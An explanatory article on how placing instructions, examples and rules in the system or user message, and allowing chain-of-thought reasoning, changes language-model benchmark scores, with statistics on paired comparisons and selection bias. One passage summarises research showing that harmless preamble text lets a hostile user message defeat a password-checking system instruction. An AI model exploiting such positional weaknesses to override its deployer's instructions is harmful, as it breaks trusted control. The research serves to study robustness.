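# How prompt placement and reasoning allowances change the measured performance of language models

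## How a benchmark score depends on the way the model is asked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and evaluators use it to measure what a language model can do. The result is usually one percentage, the share of questions the model got right. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SOTA or Luck?* that organisations use this number to choose models and funding bodies use it to judge progress.

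A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it is asked. In nearly every evaluation, the evaluator makes two choices about how to ask. The first is whether to put instructions and examples in the system message, which is reserved for standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, or in the user message, which carries the request. The second is whether to let the model write out its reasoning first or make it answer at once. Both choices change the text from which the model computes its answer.

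### From a question to a score

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

To run a benchmark, the evaluator wraps each question in a prompt with instructions, a required answer format and perhaps a few solved examples. A chat template, a fixed pattern that differs from model to model, turns the prompt into a single string. The model extends the string until it produces a stop token or hits a length limit. A script then searches the generated text for the answer, say the number after the word "Answer". If the script misses a correct answer because the format is unexpected, the score will be too low. Finally, a marking rule compares the extracted answer with the answer key and awards 1 or 0. The score is the average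 of these marks.

A single setting can change the prompt in more than one way. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, the evaluator can turn on a chat template. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, this also removes the space that the program otherwise puts between question and answer. Two laboratories can therefore give the same model different strings for the same questions.

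### How a chat template joins the messages

A developer gives a chat model a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. The model receives the chat as "just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*. A chat template produces this sequence by writing the messages one after another and putting special marker tokens around them. It usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn; without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Two models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and Hugging Face warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong set.

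The prompt format for Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, labels every message with a role. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt is a string that begins with a start-of-text marker. The system message follows, made up of a header (the word "system" between two special tokens), the system text and an end-of-turn marker. The user message has the same structure, with "user" in its header. The string ends with an assistant header. The system message is optional, and without it the user header comes right after the start marker. A system message can also contain text besides the evaluator's own. Meta's example for Llama 3.1 includes two lines giving the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date.

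DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning by itself) from early 2025, has a much barer template. The system text directly follows the start-of-text marker, with no header before it and no closing marker after it, and the marker that opens the user's turn comes next. Only its position before the first user marker distinguishes the system message. In the model card for R1, DeepSeek told users to avoid a system prompt and put every instruction in the user prompt. That advice did not last, as NVIDIA's page for the May 2025 revision of R1 lists support for a system prompt among the changes. Yet the encoding document that DeepSeek wrote for its V4 models in 2026 still shows the system text unmarked, so a model evidently can use a system message without a label around it.

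A model has to be trained to treat the system message as authoritative, because "system" is a signal within the input text. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe this authority as "not directly programmed but learned". They took a test of precise, checkable instructions, moved the constraints from the user message to the system message, and found that a model that followed them well in the first position did not always do so in the second.

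A model may not learn what its trainers intended from the signal. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 2,300 examples. In each, the system message set a task and the user message contained text that could be read either as material to work on or as a new instruction. The model learned to treat the text as material. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, however, the outputs stayed largely the same, which showed that the model was recognising certain kinds of task as instructions regardless of their role. Training on further examples with swapped messages reduced that habit but revealed a second shortcut, in which the model gave priority to whatever was nearest the start. When a few harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the key instruction,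 success on a password-checking test with a hostile user message fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the key instruction's position numbers also gradually weakened its effect.

These are small models under attack, so ordinary benchmark accuracy may not change as much. The result still matters for interpreting placement experiments, because moving text into the system message often also moves it closer to the start of the prompt. A change in score may therefore come from the text's position rather than its role.

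### Why written steps can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. If a model must answer immediately, the number of layers limits how many sequential computations it can do before producing the first answer token, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate steps allows a longer chain of computation, because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, including its own, and can therefore build on results it has already written.

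Standard transformers provably cannot solve some simple problems in an immediate answer, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, by an amount that depends on how many there are. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while a number proportional to the length adds, under standard conjectures, the ability to recognise every regular language (the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth with T written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The usual method of proof, as *On the Expressive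 Power of Transformers* (2026) describes it, is to have the transformer simulate a simple computer and store that computer's state in the tokens it writes.

Extra tokens all give a model more computation, but their effect depends on what they contain. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) compares written reasoning steps with meaningless filler. Filler adds parallel computation, but the model cannot build on it as it can on written steps, so a model with filler is strictly less powerful than one that writes out steps. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, replacing the steps with dots lowered performance.

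These theorems all concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Whether a trained model uses the space it is given for reasoning is an empirical question, and when a question only requires recalling one fact, there may be little to write down.

The reasoning setting, like the placement, ends up as text in the string. With an ordinary chat model, it is an instruction to think step by step. DeepSeek's template for V4 adds one of two markers after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One opens a block for reasoning, and the other closes the block before it contains anything, so the model goes straight to its answer. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) shows that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS takes its level of effort from a line in the system prompt such as "Reasoning: low". V4's maximum setting adds a paragraph of exhortation before the system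 message, so an evaluator who leaves the system message empty and turns the reasoning up may still be adding text where the system message goes. A model that is allowed to reason may also not do so. DeepSeek noticed that R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning, and recommended forcing every reply to begin with the marker that opens the reasoning block.

### One question in four prompts

Take a small arithmetic problem. Two placements and two reasoning settings make four prompts, and the table gives the complete text of each.

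| Prompt | Text in the system message | Text in the user message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System placement, direct answer | Reply with one line only: "Answer:" and the number. | A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many pencils are left? |
| 2. User placement, direct answer | (none) | Reply with one line only: "Answer:" and the number. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many pencils are left? |
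| 3. System placement, chain of thought | Work through the problem step by step. Then write one last line: "Answer:" and the number. | A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many pencils are left? |
| 4. User placement, chain of thought | (none) | Work through the problem step by step. Then write one last line: "Answer:" and the number. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many pencils are left? |

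In Llama 3's format, prompt 1 has the instruction under a system header and the question under a user header, with an end-of-turn marker between them. Prompt 2 has both under one user header. In R1's format, the prompts differ only in the position of the marker that opens the user's turn, which comes after the instruction in prompt 1 and before it in prompt 2. Both prompts have the same words in the same order.

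Prompts 1 and 2 require the model to answer 25 without writing any intermediate steps. Prompts 3 and 4 let it first write that 7 times 12 is 84, then subtract 59 from that written result. Any recent model will solve this problem under all four prompts, but on a problem with fifteen such steps, writing out the intermediate results may make the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

The marking rule is deliberately the same in all four cases. If the direct prompts had asked for a bare number and the others for a sentence, the extraction script could have caused a difference in scores.

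### The effects and the elicitation gap

Let S(m, p, r) be the score of model m under placement p (system or user) and reasoning setting r (off for a direct answer, on for a chain of thought). Four quantities can be calculated from these scores.

The placement effect is the user-message score minus the system-message score for the same text:

P(m, r) = S(m, user, r) − S(m, system, r)

The reasoning effect is the score with reasoning minus the score without it:

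R(m, p) = S(m, p, on) − S(m, p, off)

The interaction measures how far one effect depends on the other setting. It comes out the same whichever effect one starts from:

I(m) = P(m, on) − P(m, off) = R(m, user) − R(m, system)

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability. The elicitation gap is the distance between the score under one setting and the best score that the model reaches under any of the settings considered:

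G(m, p, r) = max S(m, p′, r′) − S(m, p, r), with the maximum over all p′ and r′

The size of G depends on which settings the evaluator tried. G is a lower limit here because the comparison includes only the four prompts above, and a fifth prompt, a tool or a second attempt might produce a higher score.

Some invented scores for two models show how the quantities behave.

| Setting | Model A | Model B |
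|---|---|---|
| System message, direct answer | 50% | 54% |
| User message, direct answer | 56% | 55% |
| System message, chain of thought | 70% | 66% |
| User message, chain of thought | 72% | 67% |

Model A has a placement effect of 6 percentage points (pp) without reasoning and 2 pp with it. Its interaction is therefore −4 pp, meaning that placement changes its score less when it can write out its steps. Model B gains 1 pp from user placement with or without reasoning, and 12 pp from reasoning under either placement, so its interaction is zero. Measured from the first row, the elicitation gap is 22 pp for A and 13 pp for B.

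Model B leads by 4 pp in the first row and trails in the other three. User placement added 6 pp to A's score and 1 pp to B's, which put A ahead by 1 pp. A change of setting reverses a ranking when it favours the trailing model by more than the original margin. Evaluators who care only about rankings can therefore ignore an effect of any size if it is the same for all models, but an uneven effect of 2 pp can reverse the order of two leading models that are 1 pp apart. Even a uniform effect matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all.

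### Sampling error and paired comparison

The formulas treat S as a known quantity, but an evaluator only sees results on n questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, regards those questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen population and estimates how far the observed score s would vary from draw to draw. For answers marked 0 or 1, this standard error is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

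and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. At a score of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 pp for 100 questions, 3.5 pp for 200 and 1.5 pp for 1,000. Questions that come in groups carry less information than their number suggests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions to each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 questions with its instructions in the system message and 65% with them in the user message. For two independent scores, the squares of the standard errors add, so the difference has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points and a 95% interval from about −4 to +14 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result is no evidence of a placement effect.

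The two runs used the same questions, though, which allows a more precise comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier; if both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference in ability. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question first and then averages. If user placement turned 14 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones, the difference would still be 5 pp, but 182 of the 200 questions would show no change, and the standard error would drop to 2.1 pp. The interval would then run from about 1 to 9 pp. If 35 answers had improved and 25 had got worse, the final scores would have been the same, but the standard error would have been 3.9 pp, too large to conclude that placement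 made a difference. Publishing results question by question lets readers distinguish these two cases.

Part of the remaining noise comes from the model itself, which may answer the same question differently on a second run. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Wang calculates how far apart two models' scores near 50% must be to pass the usual significance test on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. The gap must be 11 percentage points if the models' results are treated as unrelated, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

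Miller points out that an evaluator can remove this noise entirely when a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, by using the probability the model assigns to the right option. When the model writes a chain of thought first, the evaluator can only reduce the noise by running each question repeatedly. DeepSeek generated 64 responses per question for the R1 results that required sampling.

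With independent, equally noisy samples, measuring an interaction as precisely as either effect alone takes about twice as many questions, because an interaction combines four scores instead of two and so has twice the variance. Subtracting the scores within each question also helps here. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test from two models to any number on the same questions, and the same method can compare the four prompts instead of models.

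### Why the best of many settings scores too high

An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the highest score will also tend to report a score that is too high, even if the comparisons are paired. Each observed score is the true score plus some luck, so picking the highest favours settings that were lucky on these particular questions. Suppose the settings are equally good, and the luck that each does not share with the others has a standard deviation of 1.5 pp, about what the first paired example implies. The highest of 4 scores will then be 1.5 pp too high on average, and the highest of 20 about 2.8 pp too high.

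Xu and colleagues measured the same effect among models competing for the top of a leaderboard. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the leading score was 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 competing entries, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

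Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran automatic prompt searches for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate pool of questions and took the best. Averaged over search budgets, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value; at the smallest budget in one series, the gap was 5.2 points. The reference is the score of a rule that spreads its choice very evenly over the whole shortlist, giving a prompt that scores 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The gap therefore combines luck with the best prompt's real advantage over the average one, as Zhang and colleagues themselves caution. The 1 to 3 points are better read as an upper limit on the inflation from luck in those runs than as a measurement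 of it.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, and finds that most have published scores above the median for plausible prompts. A developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Similarly, hamel.dev's *What should go in the system prompt vs. the user prompt?* (2025) advises practitioners to try both placements and measure which does better, because models differ across providers and versions. That is sensible for building a product, but the winning score is not yet a fair estimate of how the product will perform.

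Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this applies even when nobody is training the model, because selecting a prompt is enough to cause the bias. The elicitation gap also requires separate questions, since its formula contains a maximum. If the gap is computed from a single set of questions, it can never be negative, and four equally good settings will show a gap even though none exists. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities have good reason to search hard for a strong setting, but they also need fresh questions to measure how much the search improved performance.

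## Worked examples placed in the system or the user message

Few-shot examples are solved sample questions that an evaluator puts in the prompt before the real one to show the model what kind of answer to give and in what form. Practitioners disagree about whether they belong in the system message or the user message. hamel.dev recommends putting examples and other task-specific material in the user message. After testing 12 models, Halil, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend in *LLM Shots* putting the instruction and examples in the system message and only the question in the user message.

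### One prompt divided in 25 ways

Halil and colleagues wrote every prompt in the same order, with an instruction, then zero to four examples, then the question. They changed only where the system message ended and the user message began. Without examples, that boundary can fall in three places: before the instruction, between the instruction and the question, or after the question. Each example adds one more place, which makes 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 25 layouts. Because the order is fixed, two layouts with the same number of examples differ only in the role (system or user) assigned to each piece of text.

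The 12 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and all were much less capable than the models of late 2026. Each answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. BoolQ has yes/no questions, and PIQA has questions about which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task is right. MMLU-Pro is the hard multiple-choice exam from the previous section. In SQuAD-v2, the model must quote an answer from a paragraph, or reply "False" if the paragraph does not contain one. The models had instructions to return only the answer, so the results don't show how placement affects a model that reasons first.

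### What the significance tests measure

For the three datasets with right-or-wrong answers, Halil and colleagues used Cochran's Q, which extends the paired comparison of two settings to any number of them. Suppose k layouts share the same questions. Let Cⱼ be the number of correct answers under layout j, C̄ the average of those numbers, and Rᵢ the number of layouts under which the model got question i right. Then

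Q = k(k − 1) Σⱼ (Cⱼ − C̄)² / Σᵢ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

The numerator grows as the layouts' totals differ more. Questions answered correctly under every layout (Rᵢ = k) or under none (Rᵢ = 0) add nothing to the denominator. If placement made no difference, Q would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a Q at least as large as the one observed.

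With two layouts, Q reduces to (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of questions that changed from wrong to right and c is the number that changed from right to wrong. If b = 35 and c = 15 in a set of 1,000 questions, the scores differ by only 2 percentage points, but Q is 8 and p is about 0.005.

SQuAD-v2 needed another test because its answers can be partly right. They are usually scored with F1, which measures the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. Halil and colleagues used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between the layouts' averages with the variation among scores within each layout. Ordinary ANOVA ignores that every layout had the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can hide a small effect of placement. They do not mention the paired form, which accounts for this. They cite the p-values when they call SQuAD-v2 the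 dataset with the smallest variation between layouts, but those p-values may partly reflect a less sensitive test.

Overall, 40% of their comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so placement did affect some of these scores.

### Why the average hardly moves

Halil and colleagues also summed each layout's normalised scores across all models and datasets. The totals for the 25 layouts range from 4,749 to 4,872, a spread of about 2.6%. For a score of 70%, that is a difference of less than 2 percentage points between the best and worst layouts.

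They do not explain the normalisation. For every number of examples, the totals average 4,800, or 100 for each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, so they probably divided each score by the mean for the same model, dataset and number of examples. The table below divides their totals by 48, so the average layout scores 100 in each column.

| Layout | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
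| Everything in the user message | 100.2 | 100.3 | 100.0 | 100.2 | 99.5 |
| Instruction in the system message, examples and question in the user message | – | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Instruction and examples in the system message, question in the user message | 99.2 | 101.0 | 100.8 | 101.5 | 101.4 |
| Everything in the system message | 100.6 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The third row shows the recommended layout. It scores highest in every column with examples, though never by much, and lowest in the column without them. Moving only the examples from the user message to the system message (second row to third) raises the score by a relative 1.3% to 1.8%.

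The table cannot support the paper's other recommendation, to use two or four examples, because the normalisation sets every column to the same average and so hides any benefit of having more examples. Halil and colleagues cite the low standard deviations in those two columns, but these mean only that placement matters less with two or four examples.

The 40% and the 2.6% are compatible for several reasons. A paired test on 1,000 questions can detect a difference of 2 points, as the example above showed. Effects in opposite directions also cancel out when averaged. If one model gains 4 points from a layout and another loses 4, both changes may be statistically significant even though the models' average score stays the same. Finally, Cochran's Q tests whether any of the layouts differs from the others, so a single odd layout can produce a low p-value. The most likely one is the layout that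 puts everything in the system message and leaves the user message empty, which Halil and colleagues remark no developer intended.

A total can also hide a serious failure. If one model's score on one dataset fell to half its usual level, the layout would lose about 50 points out of 4,800, or 1%. That is nearly half the largest gap within any column of the table, so one or two such failures could determine how the layouts rank.

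### Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini

Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was stable under every split on all four datasets. Halil and colleagues were unsure why and suspected its later training. The chat template is a simpler possible explanation. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, the models support only two roles, user and model, and developers should put system-level instructions in the first user prompt. A developer on Hugging Face, wuriyanto, reported this limit with Gemma 2 in *system role* in August 2024 and got the same advice. If Halil and colleagues followed it, Gemma received nearly the same string in most of their layouts. Its stability would then not show how a model handles roles, but it would be a useful check that the experiment finds no effect where there can be none.

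On BoolQ, with everything in the system message, GPT-4o mini answered "False" to every question. An average would hide this failure. Halil and colleagues express surprise because some of the examples had the answer "True". All four BoolQ examples in their appendix do, so the model was not copying its examples. A model that always answers "False" scores exactly the share of questions whose answer is "False", regardless of what it knows.

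All four BoolQ examples had the answer "True", which makes the BoolQ results harder to interpret. OpenAI's models and Qwen2.5 72B did best there with no examples, and Halil and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the dataset, but the examples may instead have biased them. The researchers advise showing a variety of answers on yes/no tasks. They used one fixed set of examples per dataset, and all four for MMLU-Pro were mathematics problems, so another set might have favoured another layout.

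### Separating role from order

Moving examples can change their role, their order relative to the other text, or both. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, varied both, with ten open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families. They kept the task instruction in the system message and the question in the user message, and put a block of five examples in one of four positions:

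| Position of the examples | Order of the text |
|---|---|
| Start of the system message | examples, instruction, question |
| End of the system message | instruction, examples, question |
| Start of the user message | instruction, examples, question |
| End of the user message | instruction, question, examples |

Placing the examples at the end of the system message or at the start of the user message gives the same word order and changes only which message contains them, so comparing these two positions isolates the effect of role. Moving the examples from the start to the end of the user message keeps their role but puts them after the question. This isolates the effect of order almost completely, although the template also adds a short line asking the model to answer. Many of the paper's most striking results come from comparing the start of the system message with the end of the user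 message, which changes both role and order.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) separates the factors further in a study of agents that receive conflicting instructions. For example, a configuration text asks for one measure of test coverage and a saved note asks for another. The study presents the two messages in both orders, then repeats both orders with the configuration text in a user message instead of a system message. The wording stays the same, including the line that labels the text as configuration. This design varies role and order independently, whereas the system message always came first in both experiments with examples.

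### Accuracy change and prediction change

Cobbina and Zhou define two measures. Accuracy change is the score with examples in a given position minus the score with no examples. Prediction change compares each position with a default, the start of the user message:

prediction change = number of answers that differ from the default / number of questions

Prediction change, the share of answers that change, includes changes that cancel out in a score. In the previous section's two invented cases of a 5-point gain, it is at least 9% in one and at least 30% in the other. It could be higher because it also counts wrong answers that change to different wrong answers. In a real case, where Qwen 1.5B sorted news articles by topic, moving the examples from the start to the end of the user message changed 45.5% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 13 points.

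Summaries almost never match word for word, so Cobbina and Zhou use a different rule to decide whether free text has changed. They score each reply by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference text. They count a change if the scores of two replies differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two quite different summaries with similar scores therefore count as unchanged.

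### Small effects of role, large effects of order

The tasks were AG News (sorting articles by topic), ARC (school science), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD, GSM8K (school mathematics), and two sets of news articles to summarise, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each had 200 test questions. The table shows the paper's scores averaged over the ten models. All measures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

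| Task and measure | Start of system | End of system | Start of user | End of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| ARC, accuracy | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 68.8 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K, F1 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
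| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |

The two middle columns show the effect of role, which is never larger than 1.3 points and changes sign between tasks. Putting the examples after the question lowers every average, by 24 points on MMLU and 15 on SQuAD. The MNLI row is almost uninformative because every model scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing among the task's three possible answers.

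Cobbina and Zhou tested the MMLU differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten models' differences by size and checks whether gains and losses balance. Models scored significantly worse with the examples after the question than with the examples in each of the other positions. Scores did not differ significantly between examples at the end of the system message and examples at the start of the user message (p = 1.000 after correction for the number of tests).

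The losses on MMLU look less like missing knowledge than like a failure to answer the right question. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 5%, and Mistral's 8×7B model from 56% to 12%. MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. In this layout the last thing before the model's reply is a solved example, and the model may have responded to that, or written something from which the script could not extract an answer. (The 93% is itself suspicious, as the much larger Qwen 72B scored 81% on the same test.)

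Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes. In a transformer, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which may give early text more influence. Training data may also have put examples in regular places. Across AG News, ARC and MMLU, scores average 0.7 points lower with examples at the start of the system message than at its end, the opposite of what would be expected if early text simply had more influence. The training-data explanation fits these scores better, though the experiment does not test it directly.

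The two experiments agree fairly well that moving examples from the system message to the user message slightly lowers scores. Over the same three tasks, Cobbina and Zhou's models scored 1.0 point higher, or about 1.3% of the score, with examples at the end of the system message than at the start of the user message. The corresponding difference in Halil and colleagues' totals is 1.3% to 1.8%. An evaluator who followed hamel.dev's advice with these models would have measured scores about a point lower on average.

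### Headline figures and the scores behind them

Cobbina and Zhou report several sizes for their main effect. The abstract lists gains of up to 6 points from early placement, while the introduction lists swings of up to 20 and then up to 50 points. The largest difference attributable to role alone on the four accuracy tasks is also 6 points, for Qwen 1.5B on MMLU and Mistral 8×7B on ARC. The larger differences all involve a change of order. The 20-point figure matches Qwen 1.5B on AG News, where accuracy falls from 76% with examples at the start of the system message to 56% with examples at the end of the user message. The 50-point figure is too low, since Cohere 8B lost 89 points on MMLU between the same two positions.

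It is less clear how much having examples helps at all, because the paper's figures for MMLU conflict. The text reports a gain of 18% over no examples when the examples are at the start of the system message. The significance test uses averages of 33.6% without examples and 68.9% with them, which would be a gain of 35 points. The paper also reports the share of answers that examples in each position corrected and spoiled. For Llama 3 3B, examples at the start of the system message corrected 9.5% of answers and spoiled 6%, for a final score of 59%, which implies a score of 55.5% without examples. The same calculation for all ten models gives an average of about 68% without examples and a gain of just over 1 point. This last set of figures fits the individual scores best, and it leaves the paper without evidence that examples help greatly on MMLU.

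The figures for prediction change have similar problems. According to the captions, the detailed counts are changes from the default position, but the default position itself has counts above zero, such as 17% for Qwen 1.5B on MMLU, when it should have none. The counts would make sense if the baseline were the run without examples. For the four tasks with free-form answers, the detailed tables show zero prediction change throughout, although the text gives rates above 90% for GSM8K. The accuracy scores are therefore a safer basis for conclusions than the reported rates of change.

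### Model size and reversals

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position, with exceptions. The next table separates the effects of role and order for each model, averaged over AG News, ARC and MMLU. The role column shows the placement effect, and a negative number means the model performed better with the examples in the system message.

| Model | Role: end of system to start of user | Order: start of user to end of user |
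|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −4.0 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | −2.0 | −13.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.3 | −8.0 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.3 | −11.0 |
| Cohere 8B | 0.0 | −31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Cohere 32B | −1.3 | −5.3 |
| Mistral 8×7B | −3.0 | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Order barely affects the two largest models, but size does not explain everything. Putting the examples last hardly changes Llama 3 8B's performance but lowers Cohere 8B's by 31 points, although both models have the same number of parameters.

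Most of the role effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Each estimate uses 600 questions, and if one answer in ten changed between right and wrong, an effect would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be statistically significant. Only the effects for Qwen 1.5B and Mistral 8×7B are that large. The average effect over the ten models is −1.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, which is weak evidence on its own.

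Within the Llama family, the better placement may depend on model size. The 3B model did better with examples in the system message on six of the eight tasks, while the 70B model did better with them in the user message on six of the eight. The examples come immediately before the question in both positions, so this difference cannot be explained by Cobbina and Zhou's proposal that a large model benefits from having the examples close to the question. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that newer models also differ in which placement works better when the text consists of rules instead of examples.

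The largest reversal comes from GSM8K, where moving the examples from the start of the system message to the end of the user message cut Llama 3 3B's F1 score from 34.8 to 11.5 and raised Llama 3 70B's from 5.9 to 41.9. F1 measures word overlap, so it depends on how much a model writes as well as on whether its answer is right, and the paper gives no exact-match results for this task. The 70B model's gain is therefore poor evidence of better arithmetic, since the model may have replied with a bare number in one layout and a full solution in the other.

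A second reversal occurred with long texts. On Booksum, where the model summarises book chapters, moving the examples from before the chapter to after it raised Qwen 72B's ROUGE-L score from 9.9 to 16.9 and Llama 3 70B's from 9.1 to 13.4, but lowered Llama 3 3B's from 17.5 to 10.2. The prompts were about 23,000 tokens long, yet the paper's general settings specify a context window (the most text a model can process at once) of 1,000 tokens. If that limit applied here, much of each prompt was cut off, and the position of the examples may have determined which part the model received.

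## Rules placed in the system or the user message

Moving worked examples between the system message and the user message changed average scores by about a point. In the main test of rules for the reply, such as a word limit or a required format, with a few rules at a time, none of the six commercial and open chat models followed the rules better when they were in the system message. This is surprising because such rules are much closer than examples to what developers use the system message for. With as many as 160 rules in one prompt, the better placement differs from model to model.

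### A task and up to three constraints

Mu and colleagues built System-IFEval from IFEval, an older benchmark whose instructions a short program can check. Each IFEval prompt combines a task with up to three constraints on the reply in a single text. The researchers had GPT-4o separate the constraints from the task and checked some of the results by hand. They put the constraints in the system message and the task in the user message. In one test, the system message asks for at least 12 placeholders in square brackets, and the user message asks for a résumé for a school leaver seeking a first job. The messages don't conflict, and a good reply satisfies both.

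The original IFEval weaves the constraints into the request, so comparing these results with it would have mixed the effect of placement with the effect of wording. Mu and colleagues therefore made a second version, IFEval-Separated, which keeps the separated wording but puts the constraints at the start of the user message, before the task. Both versions have the same words in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of putting the constraints in the system message instead of the user message.

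The table gives the strict prompt-level scores. A reply gets credit only if it meets every constraint in its prompt.

| Model | Constraints in system message | Constraints in user message | Placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 84.3% | +6.2 pp |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 79.4% | +2.4 pp |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8% | 83.8% | +11.0 pp |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0% | 86.4% | +0.4 pp |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9% | 92.1% | +4.2 pp |
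| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 77.9% | +11.3 pp |

The average effect is 5.9 pp, several times the effect of role on worked examples. All the scores fit a test of 470 prompts. With that sample size, the 95% margin of error on each difference would be 4 to 6 pp if the two runs were independent. The effects for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and the two Llama models exceed that margin, though only just for Llama 3.3 70B, while those for GPT-4o mini and Gemini fall within it. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, but it requires the result for each prompt.

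Scores may also vary between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek V3 scores 73.8% on the system version instead of 72.8%, and other models that appear twice differ by up to 1.2 points. A 1.2-point difference hardly matters for an effect of 11 points, but it is half the size of GPT-4o mini's effect.

The models really did break more constraints when these were in the system message, and the difference is not an artifact of the scoring script. A model might add a polite opening line in that condition, and so fail a check on how the reply begins. To allow for such cases, Mu and colleagues also report loose scores, which pass a reply if it meets the constraints once the first line, the last line or the formatting marks are removed. Under loose scoring the effect is 6.6 pp for GPT-4o, 11.7 pp for DeepSeek V3 and 11.5 pp for Llama 3.1 8B, slightly larger than under strict scoring.

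Speech models show a similar pattern. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested five speaking-style instructions that most spoken language models could follow, and found that most of the models failed to follow them when they were in the system message. The rest of its experiments put the instructions in the user message.

### A change of rank

DeepSeek V3 trails GPT-4o mini by 4.2 points when the constraints are in the system message and leads it by 4.4 when they are in the user message. Moving the constraints to the user message shifts the difference by 8.6 points in DeepSeek V3's favour, about twice the gap under either placement.

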